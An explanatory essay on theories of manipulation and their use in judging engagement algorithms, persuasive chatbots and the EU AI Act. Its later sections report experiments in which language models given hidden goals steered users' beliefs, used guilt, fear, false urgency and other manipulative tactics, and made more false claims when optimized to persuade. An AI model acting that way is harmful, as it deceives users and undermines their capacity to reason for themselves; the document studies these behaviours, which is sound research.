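An article in The Guardian arguing for such a right describes the worst cases as those that meet two conditions: people aren't clearly told that they are committing themselves to certain terms, and they wouldn't consent to those terms if they knew all about them. The second condition helps distinguish a subscription nobody wanted from a retirement plan most workers are glad to have joined. Both may use automatic enrollment, which Sunstein defends when it is done openly and people can easily opt out. A regulator would have to ask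 what most customers would have agreed to, since a few people may be happy with almost any terms.

Clear notice may not be enough, though. Deceptive Design, a website about manipulative interfaces, summarizes an experiment in which Luguri and Strahilevitz told every group that it had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan. The groups differed in how much people had to do to decline the plan, and the aggressive design still kept far more of them enrolled. A law that only required companies to disclose enrollment would not have prevented this, so it would also need a rule about leaving, such as a requirement that canceling be as easy as signing up.

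Neither rule requires a court to decide what manipulation is. Sunstein doubts that any precise definition captures the everyday concept, but he thinks an approximate one is enough if it picks out the practices that governments should regulate. This seems right as long as legislators use the definition to decide which practices to regulate, and the law names those practices. If they leave out flirting because it is harmless, the disagreement between Barnhill and Faden and Beauchamp about flirting makes no legal difference.

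Companies can get around the list by inventing new practices. Legislators can keep adding to it, which is slow, or include a general clause against manipulation, as the European Union has done for some AI systems. A general clause brings back some of the vagueness, but courts already apply inexact standards such as "reasonable care" and make them more definite case by case. A clause limited to commercial dealings that cost people money would be easier to apply than one covering all of social life.

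A hostile review in the Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, calls Sunstein's concern with subscriptions and cancellations extremely limited, because manipulation is nearly everywhere in advertising, and lobbyists and propagandists use it too. The reviewer has a point, since propaganda may do far more damage than an unwanted subscription. But a government with the power to punish manipulative political speech could use that power against its critics, and an approximate definition of manipulation would make that easier. In the epilogue to his book, Sunstein favors social norms against manipulation in general and legal intervention only in the most egregious cases. Voters can condemn a misleading campaign, and refuse to vote for it, without first agreeing on a statute.

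## Whether manipulation requires intention

Irving, Iago and the banks that sold overdraft protection all wanted something from the people they influenced. Most definitions of manipulation assume a manipulator like this, but they differ over what he must intend. Sunstein requires only that he be trying to influence someone's choice. Hanna adds that he must intentionally use non-rational means. Noggle's 1996 definition is the strictest, because it requires him to be trying to lead someone away from what he himself considers ideal for her.

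Suppose Janice's father tells her that he will be sick with fear if she takes her trip, and sincerely thinks she should feel guilty about that. He intends to influence her, because he wants her to stay home. But he has never thought about how such remarks work, so he hasn't chosen guilt as a way around her reasoning, and he doesn't believe he is leading her astray. If he still manipulates her, as most people would probably say, then manipulation requires neither that choice nor that belief.

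### Aims that people don't know they have

Marcia Baron proposes a weaker requirement, "a combination of intent and recklessness" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants, and he is reckless about how he does it. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) explain in *Manipulative machines* that this recklessness is a lack of concern for the other person as an agent. He need not think of himself as manipulating anyone, or even be aware of his aim. A driver who speeds through a village to catch a plane is reckless even though he doesn't intend to endanger anybody. Janice's father may treat her judgment with the same lack of care.

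On Kate Manne's view, a manipulator's aim need not be conscious. In her example, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who show her less attention than she thinks they should, and the gifts make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously mean to cause guilt, but Manne thinks she is manipulating them. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. She discusses Neal, a character in a David Foster Wallace story who tries hard to stop manipulating people and can't.

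Whether Joan seems manipulative or only generous depends on the details. If her gifts grow whenever a relative misses her birthday and shrink once he starts visiting, generosity doesn't explain them very well. But that pattern is evidence of a motive, even if Joan is unaware of it. Her case therefore shows that the intention can be unconscious, but not that manipulation needs no intention. As Pepp and colleagues point out, Manne herself still tentatively requires at least an unconscious motive.

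Young children are a problem for the more demanding definitions. A three-year-old who cries louder when his grandmother comes into the room wants a biscuit, but he has no view about what she should ideally feel. According to the encyclopedia, it is counterintuitive to say that children, or people with personality disorders that make manipulation habitual, are incapable of acting manipulatively. In his 1996 article, Noggle treats sulking children like Hansel, and denies that they act manipulatively if they really believe they are entitled to attention. It seems more natural to say that the child does manipulate his grandmother and that we blame him less because of his age.

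Werner argues that an intention to lead someone astray isn't sufficient for manipulation either. He returns to the racist school principal, who also thinks it would be good for his student to remain uneducated. One day, out of professional habit, he is more helpful and informative than he considers appropriate. By his own standards he is moving her away from her ideal condition, so Noggle's definition seems to imply that he manipulates her by teaching her well. Noggle could reply that the principal, acting from habit, doesn't intend to lead her anywhere. But the principal may notice what he is doing and carry on, and it would still be strange to call that manipulation.

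### Indifference to reasons

In his 2021 article *(Online) manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that someone acts manipulatively if and only if he meets two conditions. He aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it. The manipulator would have chosen the method even if it had revealed no such reasons, though he need not consciously think this.

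A manipulator may care whether such reasons exist but not about revealing them. A mother who lures a toddler away from a hot stove with a toy knows that he has an excellent reason to keep away, but luring him with the toy doesn't reveal that reason to him. Klenk counts this kind of influence as manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible with young children. His definition is therefore morally neutral, and he leaves it to a separate theory to explain when manipulation is wrong.

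In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaces "careless" with "indifferent", because "careless" suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan meticulously. In this version, manipulation is influence directed at a goal, by means that the influencer did not choose for the purpose of revealing reasons.

Suppose a woman urges a friend to have a mole examined. She mixes up the statistics, forgets her best argument and talks too fast. She is careless in the ordinary sense, but she isn't manipulating him, because she is trying throughout to show him why he should see a doctor. Iago, by contrast, plans every step but doesn't care whether the handkerchief gives Othello a real reason for jealousy. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares this indifference to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether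 it is true, whereas a liar intends to communicate something false.

Klenk's account has more trouble with a careful deceiver who does care about reasons. Suppose a man wants his brother to stop smoking and to understand why he should. He invents a colleague who died at fifty, choosing the details carefully, because he thinks a story will make a real danger vivid. He chooses this means in order to reveal a reason, so he doesn't seem to be a manipulator on Klenk's account, though many people would call him one. Klenk could reply that an invented death reveals nothing, even if it leads the brother to a true belief about smoking. He would then have to explain what revealing a reason involves, which he acknowledges needs further work.

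Klenk's account also has difficulty with honest people who care only about what works, such as the freelance fundraiser with the truthful script and Gorin's candidate who argues well only to get elected. Klenk accepts that such a candidate acts manipulatively. But the robber who threatens Valerie also cares only about what works, and Klenk wants to keep manipulation separate from coercion. He could say that the robber isn't indifferent, because the threat succeeds only if Valerie sees a reason to hand over her money. The fundraiser's script also succeeds only if she sees reasons to give, however, so if this shows that the robber isn't manipulating her, it shows that the fundraiser isn't either.

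Klenk's account avoids some of Werner's objections to Noggle. Egon, who thinks other people are in ideal condition when they serve his desires, is a manipulator for Klenk because he doesn't care whether his methods show anyone a reason. Werner also objects that Noggle's definition gives little guidance to people who want to avoid manipulating others, because they have to apply their own ideals and also judge what is good for someone whose needs and values may be very different. On Klenk's account, they can ask an easier question, which is whether they would still say the same thing if it didn't help the other person see a reason.

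### An algorithm that keeps what works

One question in the encyclopedia is what we should say about an algorithm that tries out many kinds of content and notification and keeps the ones that increase use of a platform. Suppose a video app's software generates and tests thousands of notifications, and "Your friends are all watching without you" gets the most teenagers to open the app. Nobody at the company wrote the message or has read it. If a marketer had chosen it to play on teenagers' fear of being left out, most people would call it manipulation.

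One answer is that manipulation does not require intention. Allen Wood holds that manipulation can occur without any person or group doing the manipulating, and gives the institution of advertising as an example. Pepp and colleagues worry that such a view could count too much as manipulation. They describe Jane, who has avoided cracks in the pavement since childhood out of superstition. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack and becomes anxious. The mud gives her a false belief and an unwarranted fear, but it would be odd to say that it manipulates her.

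They therefore add that an influence is manipulation only if its tendency to affect people in this way partly explains why it occurs. The mud's effect on Jane has nothing to do with why it looks like a crack, whereas Joan gives her gifts partly because gifts like hers make neglectful relatives feel guilty. The app's message also meets the condition, since the software keeps sending it because it gets teenagers to open the app. But the software first sent the message as a random trial, so the first recipient might not count as manipulated, though later ones do. Pepp and colleagues could answer that the company runs such trials to find messages with this effect.

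If software can manipulate people without intending to, that does not mean anyone is to blame. Pepp and colleagues think the view that manipulation needs no intention would help regulators, who could act against a manipulative system without making legally binding guesses about what people intended. But a company may agree that its software is manipulative and blame the software, so critics need a separate argument to hold anyone responsible.

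Someone who holds that manipulation requires intention can say that if the software has no intentions, it manipulates nobody, but the company may manipulate people by using it. *Introduction and overview of chapters* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) summarizes a chapter in which Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen regard the manipulator's intentions as central to what is manipulative about the way commercial websites present choices. Companies sometimes have such intentions. Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, said its creators had known they were making something that would "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology".

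But managers can intend to hold people's attention without intending to make teenagers feel left out. In the same volume, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems that maximize engagement is an emergent phenomenon, more like collective action than one person's plan. If they are right, strictly requiring intention may leave nobody to hold responsible for manipulation. It would also excuse managers who never look at the messages, because they can't intend the messages' effects. Baron's standard, which combines intent and recklessness, avoids this. The managers of the video app aim to get people to open it and don't care how the software does so, so by her standard they may be manipulating users with a message they have never seen.

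One compromise is that manipulation in the full sense requires intention, but technology can manipulate in a looser sense or exert what Sven Nyholm calls "manipulation-like" influence. The encyclopedia attributes the looser sense to Pepp and colleagues, who compare it to saying that a crime scene "suggests" something. Such talk may be useful because it leads people to criticize developers and think about regulation. But Pepp and colleagues present it as one of several options, and find it more promising to adopt a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intention. The looser sense does not by itself make anyone responsible, so critics would have to base their complaint on something else, such as Nyholm's argument that technological manipulation threatens people's opportunities for a meaningful life.

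Klenk argues that indifference is enough for manipulation. His 2024 version replaces the manipulator's aim with a function. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription, for example, has the function of keeping subscribers even if nobody intended this. YouTube's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching, and the purpose of showing them reasons to watch doesn't explain what it recommends. The same is true of the video app, whose software would replace a helpful notification with a frightening one if more people opened the frightening one. This is a large part of what seems wrong with the app.

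However, indifference is a failing in people because they can care, and the software can't. The definition is also broad enough to cover a parent who sings a lullaby, since the parent wants the child to feel calm and doesn't choose the song to reveal reasons for feeling calm. Klenk can call this permissible manipulation, but he admits that it remains a challenge to avoid classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

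Klenk's 2022 chapter gives a separate account of being manipulated. A person's behavior is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way, whatever the capacities of the person or machine that influenced it. If Iago had been a robot, Othello would have had the same complaint. To decide whether the video app's users are manipulated, we would have to ask what the company owes them and whether it has denied them that. But this account makes "he was manipulated" a moral verdict, so it faces the difficulty that Wood raised about moralized definitions. It also seems to give the wrong result for the kidnapper whom the police trick. They may do him no injustice if he has forfeited his claim to honest treatment, yet he still seems to have been manipulated.

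Finally, one could call an algorithm manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent it from influencing people manipulatively. This makes the designers responsible even for messages they neither intended nor foresaw. But suppose two companies run identical software that sends teenagers the same notification. One company tested its system thoroughly and happened to miss the message, while the other never tested anything. On this view, only the second company's software manipulates people. That is a strange conclusion, although it makes sense to blame the second company more. It seems better to use something like Pepp and colleagues' condition to decide whether the software manipulates people, and the designers' care to decide how far they are at fault. We already make a similar distinction when we say that a three-year-old manipulates his grandmother but don't much blame him.

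### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023), an early paper on the subject, divides manipulation into four parts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so helps it achieve its objective. For example, a recommendation system may have an incentive to make its users more predictable because that can help increase engagement.

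They propose using causal influence diagrams to identify incentives. In these diagrams, arrows run from a system's decisions to the things they affect, and from those things to its reward. If a path runs from the decisions through the users' beliefs or feelings to the reward, changing the users may be a means of increasing the reward. Researchers call this an instrumental control incentive. For the video app, the path runs from the notification through the fear of being left out to the opening of the app. The strength of the incentive depends on the system's power. A system that hardly affects people gains little by trying to change them, but one that can easily influence them will often gain from doing so, even if it directly optimizes their feedback.

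Intent is harder to establish. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a European rule against "purposefully" manipulative techniques and quotes a definition of intent designed for machines, under which a system intends a behavior if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. The definition is meant to separate systematic manipulation from accidents without assuming that the system reasons as a human does. It is unclear whether software that merely keeps the messages that worked is planning. A system that predicts the effect of each message before choosing one fits the definition better.

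The same paper treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. The video app illustrates the problem. A teenager can see the notification and knows the company wants her to open the app, but she can't see that the software chose those words because they worked on people like her. Whether the notification harms her depends on what she would otherwise have done that evening. The four parts therefore help describe a system, but people who agree on all four could still disagree about whether it manipulates anyone.

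*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation more narrowly, as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. This definition keeps covertness and something close to an incentive but leaves out harm, which the paper lists among the possible consequences. Shen and colleagues had found that AI agents with hidden incentives can measurably change people's beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. The paper builds on this finding, using such changes to evaluate whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counteract it.

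A change in belief is easier to measure than an intention, but honest advice changes beliefs too. The measure therefore indicates manipulation only when researchers already know that the system has a hidden objective, such as one they gave it. This is harder to know about a commercial system. The definition may also exclude the video app, because its users know that the company wants them to keep watching.

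## Persuasive AI systems judged by these accounts

Software that picks notifications gives people little to think about, but a chatbot can offer facts and answer objections, which looks much more like rational persuasion. Whether it is rational persuasion depends partly on how chatbots change people's minds. Researchers have studied this in several large experiments with large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

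### Persuasion by the number of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a language model. The researchers told the model which side to take and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, recasting the issue in moral terms or presenting facts and evidence.

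Presenting facts worked best, moving opinions 10.6 points toward the model's side, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Recasting the issue in moral terms was less effective than that instruction alone. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on average. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models whose developers had done the final training.

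Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. That is a small effect compared with what the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica hoped to achieve with data from about 87 million Facebook users. Sunstein quotes a former employee who said the firm wanted to "target their inner demons".

The researchers also used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but most of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The table shows four more comparisons.

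| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending whichever reply a second model predicted would persuade best | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the false claims were a by-product of making many claims, rather than what persuaded people. The evidence about the number of claims is also indirect, because the researchers randomly assigned strategies, not numbers of claims. Something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have contributed to their effect.

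### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders. Participants chatted by text with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers moved opinions 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI.

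The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The AI still won by 4.1 points. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

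In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These were typed conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers, and canvassers may do better face to face. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

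### One conversation under several definitions

A change of opinion doesn't by itself show manipulation, since a driver who brakes after a passenger's warning has changed his mind too. Whether the chatbots manipulated anyone depends on how the change came about, and the rival definitions differ on which parts of that process matter.

Suppose a voter opposes a new tax on flights. A chatbot gives her 37 facts in favor of the tax in 15 minutes, and she comes to support it. This does not seem manipulative under the reflective choice criterion, because she has read arguments about the question she is deciding and can object or ask for more.

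But 37 facts in a quarter of an hour is one every 24 seconds, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages may leave people less chance to think of counterarguments. They also offer three explanations of why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to her, or she may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. She responds to what the claims say in the first two explanations, but their content hardly matters in the third, where the chatbot influences her through System 1 while appearing to address System 2.

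Their data can't show which explanation is right. They point out that opinions people form without much scrutiny usually fade faster, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. This is slight evidence against the third explanation, though little of either effect remained. A better test would keep the number of claims fixed and vary their strength. If weak arguments worked as well as strong ones, Sunstein would have good reason to call the conversation manipulative.

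Now suppose that ten of the 37 facts are false. Noggle's Mistake Account gives a clearer reason to object than the reflective choice criterion does, because the voter may reflect as carefully as anyone could and still go wrong. She is also unlikely to notice the false claims, since Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and people's sense that the partner had made things up.

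The chatbot's false claims are not excused even if true ones would have persuaded her just as well. Similarly, a man who pays for a bicycle partly with forged banknotes has cheated the seller even if he had enough real money on him. Still, the woman who mixed up her statistics about the mole may also have led her friend into a mistake, so a defender of the Mistake Account has to explain how the chatbot differs from her.

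On Klenk's account, the two cases differ because the woman was trying to inform her friend, while the chatbot chose its sentences for their predicted effect on the voter's opinion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change it most. The procedure did not check whether the reply gave the person a reason to change her mind, so on Klenk's account the chatbot manipulates the voter even if everything it tells her is true.

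However, the debaters also chose the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and they could win prize money. Klenk's account may therefore count many of them as manipulators, as it does Gorin's candidate. If so, it gives us no special reason to worry about the chatbots.

As with the video app's notifications, the influence is only partly hidden. The voter can see that someone is arguing with her, but not how the software picked each reply. Telling her that she is talking to an AI may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

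A welfarist cares more about who gains from the conversation than about what to call it. Sunstein's argument that people know their own situations best is weaker here than it was for Janice's vacation, because whether a flight tax is good policy depends mostly on facts that aren't about the voter. She might end up better or worse informed than ordinary campaigning would have left her, since some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that influence could go to whoever can afford the most persuasive systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

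In the donation experiment, people gave a few pence to a children's charity. A welfarist who counts everyone's interests would probably approve. A Kantian would first want to know whether the chatbot told donors the truth about how their money would be used.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to measure manipulation separately from persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided money between two invented investment funds or chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal for two of the groups, telling it to use manipulative tactics with one and not to deceive anyone in the other. A third group read one-sided information on cards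 instead of talking to the model.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens someone's capacity to reason, and they describe the result in Noggle's phrase as a faulty mental state. What they count is simpler. Another language model read the policy conversations and looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
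- making someone doubt her surroundings
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal and no such instructions.

This measure counts a guilt trip whether or not it works, which fits the view that attempted manipulation can be wrong even if it fails. In practice, it is closer to Cohen's list of typical features than to Noggle's definition. Noggle would ask whether the guilt or fear was excessive, which we can't tell from the name of a tactic. A chatbot that made Janice feel guilty about embezzling money would be appealing to guilt, but Barnhill would not call it manipulative.

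The list of eight tactics also omits calmly stating a false statistic, although the researchers' definition covers misrepresenting information. The chatbot that gave the voter ten false claims about the flight tax might use none of the tactics, so a regulator who relied on this measure alone could approve it.

Akbulut and colleagues separately measured whether people changed their beliefs or acted on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. They call this persuasive efficacy, not manipulative efficacy, because honest arguments may have produced some of the change. The most useful comparison is between the two groups who talked to the model, because it shows roughly what the instruction to manipulate added. The researchers detected no added effect on public policy. With the instruction, the model did more to strengthen people's existing preferences about the funds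 and changed more people's minds about the supplements than it did without it.

Replies that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion, while replies that maligned others or made people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting, which would explain why fear seemed to fail.

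### Sunstein's Choice Engines

The first test case in Sunstein's 2025 book is a social media platform whose AI learns which videos each user will click on, until some users, including many teenagers, seem addicted. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (Sunstein, 2025) is more hopeful. It proposes "Choice Engines", AI tools that would help consumers choose and that the law could authorize or require. They could supply missing information and correct biases that lead people to harm their future selves, while leaving people free to decide. For example, a Choice Engine could have warned the employees who chose dominated health insurance plans.

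Sunstein also warns that Choice Engines might have biases of their own, and that ignorant or self-interested people might use them to exploit consumers. Some engines might be deceptive or manipulative, so he wants legal safeguards.

A critic in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* thinks the greatest danger is that a Choice Engine works. If an AI system knows better than choosers do, Mill and Hayek's defense of free choice fails. In the earlier illustration, *q* would be well above *p*, and a welfarist would have little to object to except people's resentment.

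The criticism is strongest against a Choice Engine that predicts what a person should have and then finds a way to get her to accept it. One that shows her the arithmetic helps her choose well herself, which raises *p*. Kantians would also object much less to this second kind, because it gives her something to base her own judgment on. But the first kind may be easier to sell, since most people choosing insurance would rather not do arithmetic.

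### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI. The ban covers a system only if it uses certain techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or to others.

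The techniques are "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, one of their examples is text or images flashed during a video too quickly for viewers to register.

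The word "manipulative" is much harder to apply, because it again raises the question of which influence counts as manipulative. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require an intention. The article's reference to a system's effect supports this reading. A company could therefore break the law with software that found a manipulative technique by trial and error.

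The condition about informed decisions is a test of reflection, much like Sunstein's, and "appreciably" is about as vague as his "sufficiently". It may handle the voter better than his criterion does, because someone with ten false facts isn't well informed, however hard she thinks about them. But the law also requires that the person would otherwise have decided differently. If an AI salesman played on a customer's fear of looking poor, and the customer would have bought the same car anyway, the ban would not apply.

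The Act's requirement of significant harm is a test of welfare. It leaves out manipulation that benefits its target, such as getting a smoker to quit by playing on his vanity, and insults to dignity that do no serious damage. Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. That understates the other conditions, which a system must also meet to fall under the ban. A chatbot whose honest advice leads to a ruinous investment does great harm without breaking this rule.

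This makes the rule narrow. A regulator might show that a chatbot deceived the voter about the flight tax and left her badly informed, but it is hard to say what significant harm she suffered by changing her opinion, particularly if she changes it back within the year. The article also mentions harm to groups, so in a case about an election, a regulator could try using Akbulut and colleagues' point that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

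A chatbot that tricks a million customers into buying a £5 subscription raises the same difficulty, because no single customer loses much. Yet Sunstein would prohibit this kind of practice first. The European Union's general clause can cover techniques that his list of named practices would miss, but it is worse at stopping small thefts from many people because it requires serious harm.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026, but the recitals explaining the amendment concern AI-generated intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not manipulation. Two months earlier, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) had found that most member states consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, partly because they had little experience of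 applying it. The enforcement rules took effect only on 2 August 2026. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment. Regulators and courts have therefore had little chance to decide how much impairment is "appreciable" or how much harm is "significant".
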